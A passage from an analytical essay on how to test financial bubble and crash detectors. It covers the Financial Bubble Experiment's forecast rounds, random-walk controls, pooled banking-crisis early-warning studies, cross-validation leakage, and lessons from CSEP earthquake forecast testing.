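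The results of the first round lack a control, which would show how far prices fall when there is no bubble at all. A random walk provides one. For a random walk without a trend, the expected largest fall from a peak is

$$E[\text{largest fall}]=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sigma\sqrt{T}\approx 1.25\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

where $\sigma$ is the annual volatility and $T$ is the length of the period in years. With a volatility of 25% and a period of six months, this gives 1.25 × 0.25 × 0.71, or about 22%. The formula works with logarithms of prices, and converted to an ordinary percentage the figure is about 20%. The 11 to 13% falls in the experiment are well below it.

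In a random walk, the gap between the current position and the highest point so far behaves like the distance from the starting point. The largest fall therefore has the same distribution as the greatest distance the walk reaches from its start in either direction, which gives both the formula and the chance of a fall of any particular size.

Volatility differs between the assets, so the next table repeats the calculation with a rough volatility for each one instead of 25% for all. These figures are typical of such markets and were not measured over those six months. The period is six months for Brazilian shares and gold, and just over four months for cotton, which was added later.

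| Asset | Largest fall | Assumed volatility | Expected largest fall | Chance of a fall at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 11% | 25% | 20% | 93% |
| Gold | 13% | 18% | 15% | 55% |
| Cotton | 12% | 30% | 19% | 88% |

All three falls were smaller than we would expect from a random walk. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed volatilities, since the falls would be about average only if volatility had been as low as 13% for Brazilian shares, 16% for gold and 17% for cotton. A price that is still climbing tends to have smaller falls than one without a trend, so the control somewhat underrates the forecasts if the alternative to a bursting bubble is a continuing boom. But only a very strong trend would make falls of this size remarkable in Brazilian shares or cotton.

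The estimate for the bond index does have to include a trend, because the index was rising at 9.1% a year and corporate bonds are not very volatile. With that growth and a volatility of 2%, the expected largest fall over six months is about 0.8%, and the actual fall was 0.7%.

### Wide windows

The second hypothesis was about timing, so the size of the falls might matter less if they began when the group said they would. But the windows covered much of the period in which a fall could have happened. The wide window for gold began before the forecast was made and ended more than four months after the results came out, so it included every possible date. The wide window for cotton covered about 86% of the days between the forecast and the last prices in the results. The one for Brazil covered only about 26%, which made that forecast the most demanding of the three.

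If the largest falls had begun on random days, on average about 2.1 of the three would have started inside the wide windows. The gold and cotton falls did, while the Brazilian fall began outside them. The comparison is rough because the largest fall of a period is not equally likely to begin on every day. It gives no sign that the forecasts timed the falls better than chance, though three cases would hardly be enough to show it.

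The group's stated method excluded fits that put the end of the bubble more than six months away when calculating the windows. It could therefore never forecast that a bubble would last another two years, even if most of the fits gave that result.

### The second round: seven assets

The next round covered seven assets, with windows for four of them: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq and an index of American property shares. Woodard and colleagues dated their analysis 12 May 2010 but did not post its hash until 31 May. By then all four wide windows had opened. This is a problem even if nobody cheated, because a hash proves only that a document existed on the day of posting, and world share prices had fallen during those 19 days.

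The Nasdaq forecast's narrow window of most likely dates ran from 5 July to 12 August. The index had peaked in late April, before the analysis, and it reached its low for the year on 2 July, the last trading day before the window opened. An investor who waited for the window to open before selling would have sold near the year's low.

The researchers had also changed the method's settings, fitting the curve to stretches of 110 to 1,500 days in the first round and 91 to 1,092 days in the second. They were also still adding measures of success. Researchers should improve their methods, but these changes mean that the results of several rounds cannot simply be combined as a test of one detector.

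### The third round: one correction, many hits

The last round was the largest, with 27 assets and windows for 25 of them. Woodard and colleagues posted the hash on 12 November 2010, two days after the last prices they had used, a clear improvement. They later gave these forecasts "somewhat subjective" scores of −1, 0 or 1.

Their scores look good at first. They gave 24 of the 27 bubble diagnoses a 1 and the other three a 0. Of the 25 forecasts of when the bubble would end, 15 scored 1 and five scored 0. Three failed, scoring −1, and these were for Taiwanese shares, Starbucks and the equipment rental company United Rentals. The scores for the other two, copper and sugar, are unclear.

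But the 25 outcomes were not independent. The researchers marked at least 20 of the 25 assets as having had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the date of their last data. By then, 23 of the 25 wide windows had opened, so a single bad week in world markets fell inside nearly all of them.

| | Scored 1 | Scored 0 | Scored −1 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as sharing the correction | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
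| The other five | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The scores of the five assets outside the shared correction add up to zero. Two of the five were successes, but one of them, the Major Market Index of large American companies, probably fell with the rest of the market. The other, the forecast for the technology company F5 Networks, was a real success. Its wide window did not open until December, and the company's shares lost about a fifth of their value in one day in January 2011, well inside even the narrow window.

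The 25 forecasts cover one group of 20 and five separate assets. The formula for the effective number of cases, used earlier for American industries, makes them equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasts if the outcomes in the group are identical, and about 3 if $\rho$ is 0.5. The scores within the group differ, so 1.5 is too low, but the true number is much closer to 3 than to 25.

The group deserves some credit for the correction, because it had picked out assets that had climbed steeply and many of them then fell together. A defender could call that one correct forecast about world markets. But the correction may have begun before the hash was public, since "within three days" of 10 November includes the days before it. The correction was also brief in several markets. The Nasdaq-100 was above its November level by early 2011. Cotton, whose narrow window was only two days long, fell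 sharply in mid-November and scored 1. By March 2011, however, it cost more than $2 a pound, far above its November peak, so by the measure most buyers would use, the bubble had not ended.

The scores for whether a bubble existed are even harder to interpret. AutoZone, an American car parts retailer, was one of the two assets for which the group diagnosed a bubble without giving a window. The diagnosis scored 1, but the shares roughly tripled over the next five years.

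### Shanghai in 2009 and 2015

The group's best-known successes are two forecasts for Chinese shares. In July 2009 it predicted that the Shanghai index, which had gained 50% in four months, would soon fall. The blog post *sse composite index bubble ii* (2009) quotes a magazine report that the index began to slide on 4 August and lost almost 20% in two weeks. The blogger noticed that the magazine gave the forecast as a fall "by 10 August", while an earlier account had put it between 17 and 27 July with a probability of 60%. These dates most likely came from a wide and a narrow window, as in the later experiment. If so, the slide began within the wide window but eight days after the narrow one ended.

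This result is more impressive than any of the first four in the experiment. For an index with a volatility of 35%, the expected largest fall in a fortnight is about 8%, so a drop of nearly 20% is much larger than usual, though only half the size of a 40% crash.

In 2015 the fall was large enough. The group published a warning about Chinese shares in its monthly report at the beginning of June, and the Shanghai index peaked on 12 June. It lost about a third of its value in less than four weeks and more than 40% by late August. The random-walk control cannot easily explain this fall, because a random walk has only about a 1.5% chance of falling that far within six months if its volatility is 30%, and about a 9% chance if it is 40%.

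The 2015 warning was a real success, made publicly and in advance, but on its own it doesn't show how well the method works. The monthly reports cover many assets, and a fair count would need every warning in them, including those that nobody wrote up afterwards. A much simpler rule based on the size of the price run-up would also have worked here, since the index had more than doubled in a year. An LPPLS fit adds something only if it gives better timing than that rule, and a single crash cannot establish that.

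### A warning about American houses

In March 2022, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, working with Peter Phillips and Shuping Shi, reported signs of a brewing bubble in the American housing market. The PSY test had found explosive growth in house prices relative to rents. They did not forecast a crash, and they said they did not expect a repeat of the 2007 to 2009 crisis.

Mortgage rates then rose from under 5% to around 7%, which should have pushed prices down sharply if the market was overpriced. Adjusted for inflation, house prices fell by only about 5% between mid-2022 and early 2023. By 2024 they had recovered most of that loss and were close to their level at the time of the warning.

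As a warning of a 40% fall within two years, this was a false alarm. That threshold is too strict for houses, though. Even in the American slump that began at the end of 2006, prices fell only 13% in the first two years, according to the series that Whitehouse and colleagues used. The alarm was also false by that lower standard. But the economists' actual claim was that growth was explosive at the time. Flat prices afterwards don't refute this, because an overpriced market can correct itself slowly while incomes and rents catch up. Flat prices would also follow if there had been no bubble, so they don't confirm the claim either.

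### LinkedIn at different horizons

The choice of horizon matters most when a forecast has no deadline at all. In May 2011, Robert Jarrow, Younes Kchia and Philip Protter tested the shares of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, a few days after their first day of trading, and concluded that they were in a bubble. Their test is different from the PSY and LPPLS ones. It estimates how quickly a share's volatility increases as its price goes up. In their theory there is a bubble if

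$$\int_{a}^{\infty}\frac{x}{\sigma(x)^2}\,dx<\infty$$

where $x$ is the price, $a$ is any positive starting price and $\sigma(x)$ is the size of the price's random movements at that level. The integral is finite only if these movements grow faster than the price itself. Since it runs to infinitely high prices, the result depends on how the researchers extend a curve that they could observe only over the narrow range in which LinkedIn had traded.

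The shares cost about $90 at the time. The table gives approximate prices at later dates.

| Date | Price | Change since the call |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | $63 | −30% |
| May 2012 | $100 | +11% |
| May 2013 | $175 | +94% |
| June 2016, Microsoft's offer | $196 | +118% |

The call that LinkedIn was in a bubble looked right at the end of 2011, after the stock had fallen roughly 45%, from about $110 in July to about $60 in late November. Within a year the call looked wrong. It still counts as correct under the rule that Greenwood and colleagues used for industries, which counts any 40% fall that begins within two years. Yet someone who bought on the day of the call and held until Microsoft's offer would have more than doubled their money. Jarrow, Kchia and Protter claimed only that a bubble existed, so none of these outcomes contradicts them.

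## Does pooling many countries and markets give a fairer test?

Forecasts fixed in advance are the cleanest evidence, but collecting enough of them on large crashes would take decades. Researchers who want more cases now can use other countries, other kinds of financial crisis, and artificial markets in a laboratory or on a computer. This raises the number of cases from a handful to dozens or even thousands, but many of the new cases are parts of the same event or are only loosely related to the crash an investor worries about.

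### Choosing the alarm level

Most pooled tests evaluate early-warning indicators, such as private debt growth, which give one reading per country each month, quarter or year. An indicator becomes a detector when someone chooses the level at which it raises an alarm.

In their work on currency crises in the 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart chose the alarm threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false positive rate divided by the hit rate. They set the threshold as a percentile of each country's own history. At the 80th percentile, for example, the alarm is on whenever a country's credit growth is in the top fifth of its record. The same percentile therefore corresponds to different rates of credit growth in different countries.

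The ratio of false positive rate to hit rate, where lower is better, favours detectors that hardly ever raise an alarm, as does the ratio of hit rate to time under alarm. An alarm threshold that catches 80% of the months before crises, with a false positive rate of 10%, has a ratio of 0.125. A threshold that catches only 10% of those months, with a false positive rate of 1%, scores better, at 0.10.

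Later studies weigh missed crises against false alarms directly. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, use the loss

$$L=\mu\,(1-h)+(1-\mu)\,f$$

where $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $\mu$ the weight on missed crises. They compare this loss with the best that someone could do with no information, by always or never raising an alarm:

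$$U=1-\frac{L}{\min(\mu,\,1-\mu)}$$

They call $U$ the relative usefulness. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than a constant answer, and negative for one that is worse. With $\mu$ at 0.5, it reduces to $h-f$, the measure Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts, and the two alarm levels above score 0.70 and 0.09. With $\mu$ at 0.6, they score 0.60 and −0.36, so a constant alarm would be better than the second level.

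Equal weights, with a $\mu$ of 0.5, make one missed pre-crisis quarter as bad as about nine false alarms. This is because $h$ and $f$ are both rates, and the data that Beutel and colleagues use contain about nine quiet quarters for every quarter shortly before a crisis. A central bank might well accept that trade-off, but a fund manager who loses clients with each false alarm might not.

### Three currency models and the Asian crisis

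In July 1997 Thailand's currency collapsed, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well three models proposed before the crisis would have predicted it. This is close to a prospective test, because the designers could not have adjusted their models to fit the outcome.

The Kaminsky model combines monthly indicators into a probability of a crisis within 24 months. Someone using it just before the Thai collapse could have estimated it only on data up to April 1995, because the 24-month outcomes for later months were not yet known. Berg and Pattillo kept to this limit and then computed probabilities for 23 countries over the next 20 months. Of these 460 country-months, 122 were followed by a crisis within 24 months.

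Any probability above 25% counted as an alarm. The model raised 83 alarms, of which 31 were right, a precision of 37% against a base rate of 27%. It caught 25% of the pre-crisis months, and its relative usefulness, with equal weights, was 0.10. With the threshold at 50%, it caught only 4% of those months.

Berg and Pattillo report that this is better than guessing, with a p-value of 0.014. The standard test gives that figure if it treats all 460 country-months as independent, which they are not. Each country contributes at most 20 months, so the 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven countries, and several of those crises were part of the same panic. If the 460 months were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.25.

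The model did better at ranking countries by how badly the 1997 crisis would hit them, with a correlation of 0.54 between the predicted and actual rankings. But it ranked the Philippines and Brazil highest, and put Thailand, which came first in the actual ranking, 16th out of 23 and Indonesia joint 18th.

The other two models were no better than guessing. One of them, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69% of the differences in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's devaluation in December 1994, but its best version explained 5% of the differences in the 1997 rankings.

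Tornell then published a slightly different version which, fitted only to the Mexican episode, predicted the 1997 crises well, though the changes came after 1997. Berg and Pattillo are confident that future papers will "predict past crises," but they cite a later test in which Tornell's new version did poorly on the crises of 1998.

People can interpret the same results differently. In their 1998 working paper, Pattillo and Berg called the results "mixed but somewhat encouraging". A year later they described them as "generally though not unambiguously negative".

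Berg and Pattillo also point out that if a government acts on a warning in time to prevent a crisis, the table records a false alarm. This problem affects any warning people take seriously.

### Fifty banking crises

The most impressive pooled result comes from *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), which studied banking crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Its main sample has 50 crises, each defined as either a banking panic or a fall of more than 30% in bank shares together with widespread bank failures. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer worked on both this paper and the earlier study of American industry run-ups.

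Credit growth by itself was only a weak predictor. When private debt relative to national income had grown one standard deviation more than average over three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 5 percentage points higher. The chance rose much more when credit and asset prices had boomed together.

Greenwood and colleagues therefore defined a "red zone". A country is in the business red zone if its growth in business debt over three years is in the top fifth of the sample and its growth in share prices is in the top third. The household version uses household debt and house prices. They also tried a looser "yellow zone", with debt growth in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds.

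| Alarm | Country-years under alarm | Share with a crisis in the next three years | Crises with an alarm in the three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business yellow zone | 309 | 23% | 33 of 50 |
| Base rate | | 12% | |

The chance of a crisis after a business red zone is nearly four times the base rate, about the same ratio as for American industries whose prices had doubled. The signal also misses 60% of crises. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that crises are predictable enough to justify acting early, unless false alarms are implausibly costly compared with missed crises.

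The precision figures come from fewer events than the second column suggests. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, so one crisis counts as three correct alarms. The 79% in the fourth row is based on seven crises. Consecutive alarms can also count against the detector. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis began in 2007, so under the three-year rule the first two alarms were false and the next three were correct.

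Booms also happen in many countries at once. In 2007 a third of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone, so that year alone may account for as many as 14 of the 75 alarms. Greenwood and colleagues therefore calculated their standard errors in several ways. For one of their main results, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error was 5.6 when they treated every country-year as independent, but 3.1 when they allowed for correlation across countries and neighbouring years.

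Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the drop from 5.6 to 3.1 is like dividing the sample by (5.6/3.1)², or a little over 3. The 75 alarms would then count as about 23 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the 45% precision would run from roughly 25% to 65%. Even the bottom of that range is twice the base rate, which is much better evidence than any single market can provide.

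The alarm levels come from the full sample, so an alarm in 1985 depends partly on credit growth in 2005. When Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the levels each year from earlier data only, the results weakened a little. A business red zone raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and a household red zone raised it by 24 points instead of 30.

This may not help an investor much. The crisis list used for the pooled evidence includes 112 episodes in which bank shares fell by more than 30%, and only 41 of those came with widespread bank failures. A rule that predicts banking crises may therefore miss most large falls in bank shares, and is even less likely to catch falls in technology shares. The pooled evidence also doesn't show whether the PSY test or the LPPLS model works, because the red zone uses neither.

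Other lists of crises also differ from this one, which has British crises starting in 1973, 1991 and 2008. Another widely used list moves two of those dates by a year, and a third adds crises in 1984 and 1995. The chance that a crisis starts in a given year is 4.0%, 2.6% or 3.6%, depending on the list, partly because the lists cover different countries and years. Greenwood and colleagues report similar results with all three.

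### Machine learning against logistic regression

Beutel and colleagues compared methods on a pooled sample covering 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. The 10 indicators included credit, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account. Each method estimated the chance that a crisis would begin between 5 and 12 quarters later.

The benchmark was logistic regression, which multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The other four methods used machine learning and can fit much more complicated patterns. For instance, a nearest-neighbour method finds the past quarters that most resemble the current one, and a random forest averages the answers from many branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

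Beutel and colleagues first scored each method on the data used to fit it. Then they moved from mid-2005 to the end of 2016 one quarter at a time, refitting the methods and setting the alarm levels with earlier data only. A forecast made in early 2006 generally used cases up to early 2003, because it was too soon to know whether a crisis would follow the later ones. The table gives the relative usefulness with all 10 indicators and equal weights.

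| Method | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest went from almost perfect to useless. Beutel and colleagues explain why a score near 1 is suspicious. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half. Someone who knew these chances exactly would raise an alarm in the high-risk quarters, with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The best possible usefulness is then 0.60, and a method that scores higher on past data has fitted chance patterns in that data.

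Logistic regression scored better on new data, although methods normally do worse. The test period probably explains this. Of the 22 crises, 13 came before the global crisis of 2007–08, and most of the other nine were part of it. That crisis followed booms in credit and house prices, which the indicators cover. When Beutel and colleagues used only general economic indicators such as growth, inflation and interest rates, every method scored below zero, including logistic regression.

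If we treat the nine later crises as one group, the formula for the effective number of cases gives 1.8 when $\rho$ is 0.5, and 1 when the outcomes are identical. So the table mostly shows which methods would have worked in 2008. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that this crisis dominates their test, and that other methods or larger datasets might change which method performs best.

In an earlier comparison by Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin, however, most machine-learning methods outperformed logistic regression. Beutel and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the different result. More than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters in that earlier study came after the test began, so the first forecasts depended on a few influential cases. In Beutel and colleagues' own study, nearly 60% of the pre-crisis quarters were available for training from the start.

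Beutel, List and von Schweinitz checked their result with different weights, growth rates instead of gaps from trend, a shorter sample and another list of crises. Logistic regression with all 10 indicators remained the best model overall, although changing the list of crises affected the scores most. The journal version, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, reports the same conclusion. The programs are public, but according to a note in *Codes for Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (JFS, 2019)*, some of the data belong to the Bundesbank and cannot be shared, so outsiders can't fully repeat the test.

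### Why random splits leak

Several studies that favour machine learning use cross-validation. The researcher divides the data at random into, say, five parts, fits the method to four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. This works well if the cases are independent, such as when each is a different patient.

Observations in country panels are not independent. Suppose a random 20% of them are held out for testing, including Sweden in the second quarter of 2006. There is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training data include at least one of the neighbouring quarters for Sweden. Most indicators hardly change from one quarter to the next, so the training data nearly always contain almost the same case along with its answer. They probably also include Denmark and Britain in the same quarter.

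An invented example shows how far this can inflate a score. Suppose there are 15 countries with 184 quarters of data each, and a single crisis hits nine of them at the same time. The eight quarters before the crisis count as pre-crisis in those nine countries. Suppose also that a detector uses no economic theory and raises an alarm in all 15 countries on any date when many countries in its training data were about to have a crisis. Such dates can be identified from the oil price, which is much the same for every country.

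With a random split, this detector catches all 72 pre-crisis quarters and raises 48 false alarms in 2,688 quiet ones, for a usefulness of 0.98. If the tester removes the whole pre-crisis period from the training data for every country, the detector never raises an alarm and scores 0. Leaving out one country at a time would not reveal this failure, because the training data from the other countries would still show which dates came before the crisis.

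Published scores are consistent with this kind of leak. Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for a random forest in cross-validation, and Beutel and colleagues think such scores are inflated. The two studies differ in data and design, so comparing that score with the one for Beutel and colleagues' own random forest does not measure the leak. Beutel and colleagues also cite work on predicting civil wars, which found that scores were badly inflated when researchers used cross-validation both to choose a method's settings and to grade it. They used cross-validation only to choose settings, on data from before the test period, and in a version designed for data that are correlated across countries and quarters.

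To hold out a whole crisis, the tester removes every country's data for the years around it, plus a margin as long as the forecast horizon, then fits the method to the remaining data and forecasts the missing years. Repeating this for each crisis keeps data from the same crisis out of both the fit and the test, but it leaves only one test per crisis, perhaps four or five in all. It also means that a method can be fitted to data from 2008 and then tested on 1990. To imitate real use, the tester has to fit the method only to data from before each forecast, which leaves even fewer tests.

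Greenwood and colleagues ran a similar test by ending their sample in 2000, which excludes the global financial crisis. The business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger, so the red zone's success does not depend on 2008. But this test still used alarm levels set from the full sample. When they also reset those levels using data from before 2000, the results became somewhat weaker, mainly because the threshold for a boom was lower. For example, the three-year growth in business debt needed for an alarm fell from 9.0 to 6.7 percentage points of national income.

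The researchers knew about 2008 when they decided to combine credit with asset prices. They reply that Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger were already writing about debt-fuelled booms in the 1970s. That is a fair defence of the general idea, but not of the choice of three years, the top fifth and the top third. They report that other cut-offs give similar results.

### Stock-market bubbles in ten countries

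Pooling is harder for bubbles than for banking crises because there is no agreed list of bubbles. In *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Stock Market Bubbles*, Herwartz and Kholodilin (2014) therefore drew up several alternative chronologies for 10 developed economies over at most 40 years, each marking every period as a bubble or not. They then used logistic regression to test how well 13 economic and financial variables could predict those marks, both in-sample and out-of-sample.

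Using several chronologies is sensible because it shows whether a predictor works only with one way of dating bubbles, but it can't show that any of the dates are right. If every chronology marks a justified boom as a bubble, a predictor gets credit for "detecting" it. Out-of-sample testing doesn't fix this, because the same rules date the bubbles in the test period. The exercise measures how well someone could anticipate periods that meet the researchers' definition of excess valuation, which is useful to people who accept that definition.

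A pooled sample also contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Ten countries over 40 years give at most 400 country-years, and share prices in rich countries tend to boom and slump together. A test that holds out the late 1990s in one country but keeps the same years for the other nine in the training data has the leak described above.

### Markets where the value is known

In laboratory markets, researchers know what the asset is worth, so they can check whether a detection method has correctly identified a bubble. Since the 1980s, economists have paid volunteers to trade an artificial share with known dividend odds. In a standard design, the share pays a random dividend averaging 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and is worthless afterwards. To someone indifferent to risk, it is therefore worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each round. Prices often climb well above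 this value and collapse towards the end, even though the traders have all the information they need to calculate it. The bubbles usually shrink when the same people play a second or third time.

These experiments are good evidence that bubbles can exist, because no hidden growth in dividends can explain the prices. They are much less useful for evaluating detectors. Fifteen rounds give only 15 average prices, while the shortest window in the PSY test of the Nasdaq was 38 months long. The value also falls steadily, so a price that stays at $3.60 is a growing bubble that a test for explosive prices would miss. The experiments also differ from real markets, where shares have no fixed last day and traders can borrow, lose their savings or move to another market.

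Researchers also know where the bubbles are in prices they simulate, and they have used such prices to measure how often the PSY test and the log-periodic models raise false alarms. Simulated prices are less useful for measuring hit rates, which depend on the kind of bubble the researcher simulates. Beckers (2015), in *The Real-Time Predictive Content of Asset Price Bubbles for Macro Forecasts*, found that the success of every indicator in his simulations depended on its exact settings and on the characteristics of the bubbles. He suggests combining several indicators. A combination may be less sensitive to any one setting, but the researcher still has to decide what a realistic bubble looks like.

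Simulation can also show how well a perfect detector would do. Beutel and colleagues describe a model economy, built by Frédéric Boissay, Fabrice Collard and Frank Smets, in which credit booms cause crises. Even someone who always knew the true probability of a crisis in this economy would miss about a third of crises, because the final trigger is random. Logistic regression came close to that limit when trained on enough simulated data. If real crises are similar, a detector that catches four out of six may already be as good as possible, and catching all six would be partly luck.

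## What should a method have to show before it is trusted?

Users can ask for a record that a method's designers had no chance to improve afterwards, with better results than a simple rule would have given, but they can't reasonably ask for a flawless one if even a perfect detector would miss some crises. Seismologists have been collecting such records for about twenty years. Doing the same for financial crashes would be difficult mainly because it would take so long.

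### A test protocol

Each forecast has to be specific enough for a stranger to score. For example, a forecast might read, "On 1 March 2027, there is a 35% chance that American semiconductor shares will fall at least 40% from a high before 1 March 2029." It would also specify the index and whether dividends count. Nobody could decide afterwards that a levelling-off was a crash, or that a failed alarm was just early.

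A method's designers should give a working copy of their program to an outside body, which runs it on a fixed schedule and saves the data used in each run. The designers then can't retune the method unnoticed, and later revisions to the data can't affect its record. They can still improve the method, but the new version starts with an empty record. The Financial Bubble Experiment sealed its forecasts but let its researchers change the settings between rounds.

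Frozen programs also allow what *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls delayed prospective testing, in which testers run an old model on data that its designers could not have seen. For example, testers today could run a detector frozen in 2015 on a decade of new prices. To avoid hindsight bias, they would have to include every detector frozen at that time, not just those that people remember as successful.

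A method's record should cover every market on a list drawn up in advance, including the months when the method raised no alarm. Otherwise the record will leave out missed crashes and any alarms that nobody wrote about. The designers should also disclose how many variants they tried, so that others can correct for that number.

Forecasts should be probabilities, because a verdict of "bubble" could mean a 30% risk of a crash or a 90% risk. With probabilities, testers can also use a proper scoring rule and spot a detector whose forecasts are exaggerated.

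Each flagged asset also needs a control, an asset that had risen about as much by the same date and was about as volatile, but was not flagged. If both then fall in a worldwide slump, the fall does not count in the detector's favor. Controls would have exposed this problem in the last round of the Financial Bubble Experiment, where one bad week in world markets fell inside nearly all the forecast windows. They can't help with a warning about the whole world market, since there is no second world market to compare it with.

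Testers should also compare the detector with a simple rule, such as the doubling rule for American industries. If the rule raises more alarms than the detector, they can toss a biased coin to decide which of the rule's alarms to keep, a method Luen and Stark describe for earthquakes.

The doubling rule is harder to beat when its threshold is stricter. Raising the threshold from 100% to 125% increases the rule's precision from 53% to 76%. An investor who waited for prices to rise a little further could therefore have matched a detector that picks out half of the doublings and is right 75% of the time. The detector would improve on the rule only if its alarms came earlier.

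Industries in the same boom are not independent cases, so testers should resample whole episodes to estimate how much luck affects a score, and hold out whole crises in any backtest. To resample, they put all the technology industries of 1999 and 2000 in one group, do the same for every other episode, and draw groups at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. Then they recalculate the score, and repeat the draw and the calculation thousands of times. With only four or five episodes, even this method gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

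Someone other than the designers should then apply the scoring rule. Designers who score their own work can usually find a reason to count a doubtful case as a success, even when they are trying to be fair.

### How seismologists test forecasts

Most of this protocol already exists in earthquake research. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of testing centres, known as CSEP, that grew out of a contest in California. Teams had to submit their forecasts before 1 January 2006 and then wait five years for the results. By 2018 CSEP had four centres testing more than 400 models and versions of models.

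CSEP divides a region into small cells and earthquake sizes into narrow ranges. For each cell and range, every team states how many earthquakes it expects in a given period. The record therefore includes forecasts of quiet, given as very low numbers, as well as alarms. The teams agree in advance on the official earthquake list and the scoring methods, and nobody may reinterpret the data later. If a team's forecasts change from day to day, the team submits its source code, which the centre runs automatically.

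Testers check whether the number, locations and sizes of the earthquakes are consistent with each forecast. They also compare a new model $Z$ with a benchmark, model 1, by calculating the information gain per earthquake:

$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\lambda_Z(n)}{\lambda_1(n)}-\frac{\hat N_Z-\hat N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observed earthquakes, $\lambda(n)$ is each model's forecast rate for the cell and size of earthquake $n$, and $\hat N$ is each model's forecast total. The second term prevents a model from scoring higher by forecasting earthquakes everywhere. If both models forecast the same total, and the new one forecast twice the benchmark's rate wherever an earthquake struck, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69.

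*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) contains the result most relevant to bubble detectors. HKJ, the best model in the original contest, mostly assumes that larger earthquakes will strike where small ones have been common. Rhoades and colleagues later combined it with rival models to make 16 hybrids and fitted them to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. Most of the hybrids beat HKJ on those same earthquakes, five of them significantly, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The best gain was above 0.5.

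Bayona and colleagues then tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that struck between 2011 and 2020. None performed significantly better than HKJ. The hybrids for southern California forecast about 44 earthquakes per decade, but only 13 and 16 occurred in the two test areas there. The forecasts were too high partly because the designers had fitted the hybrids to a period that included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and its aftershocks. A bubble detector tuned on the crashes of 2000 and 2008 could easily go wrong in the same way, since it would have only two events to fit, while the southern California models had 22.

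Clusters also make earthquake forecasts hard to score. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 struck a single cell in Nevada. The usual score treats them as independent, which lowered HKJ's score for that cell by about 20 points. Bayona and colleagues also tried a score that counts only whether a cell had any earthquakes, which reduced the penalty to about 6 points. Most models still failed to describe where the earthquakes struck.

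Results for short-term forecasts are more encouraging. The preprint *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* evaluates 27 models that produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with their locations and 95% with their sizes. Newer models did better than older ones. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* that the ranking of models stayed stable over ten years, so a decade was enough to separate better models from worse ones, at least roughly.

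Even a well-run archive can lose part of its record. In the *Supplementary material* to the preprint, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report that processing failures permanently destroyed some forecasts and that a licensing problem ended one model's run. A bubble test would have to keep its programs working for much longer.

CSEP has not solved the problem of rare events. Schorlemmer and colleagues write that testing ideas about the largest earthquakes in a single region "may take decades or centuries", and suggest pooling data from the whole world. Pooling would help less with crashes, because a crash on Wall Street usually spreads within hours, whereas a large earthquake in Chile rarely sets off one in Japan. Financial regulations and ways of trading change all the time, while faults change very little in a century. Unlike a fault, a market can also move in response to a published forecast.

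### Waiting for 28 alarms

How long would a prospective test of a bubble detector take? Suppose a detector looks at American industries that have just doubled and flags half of them. Historically, 52.5% of such industries crashed within two years (21 of 40). The designers say the crash rate among the flagged ones is 75%. The number of flagged cases needed to tell these rates apart is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

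where $p_0$ is 0.525 and $p_1$ is 0.75. The 1.645 limits the chance that a useless detector passes to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a good one an 80% chance of passing. The answer is about 28. An exact calculation gives 30 cases, of which at least 21 would have to crash.

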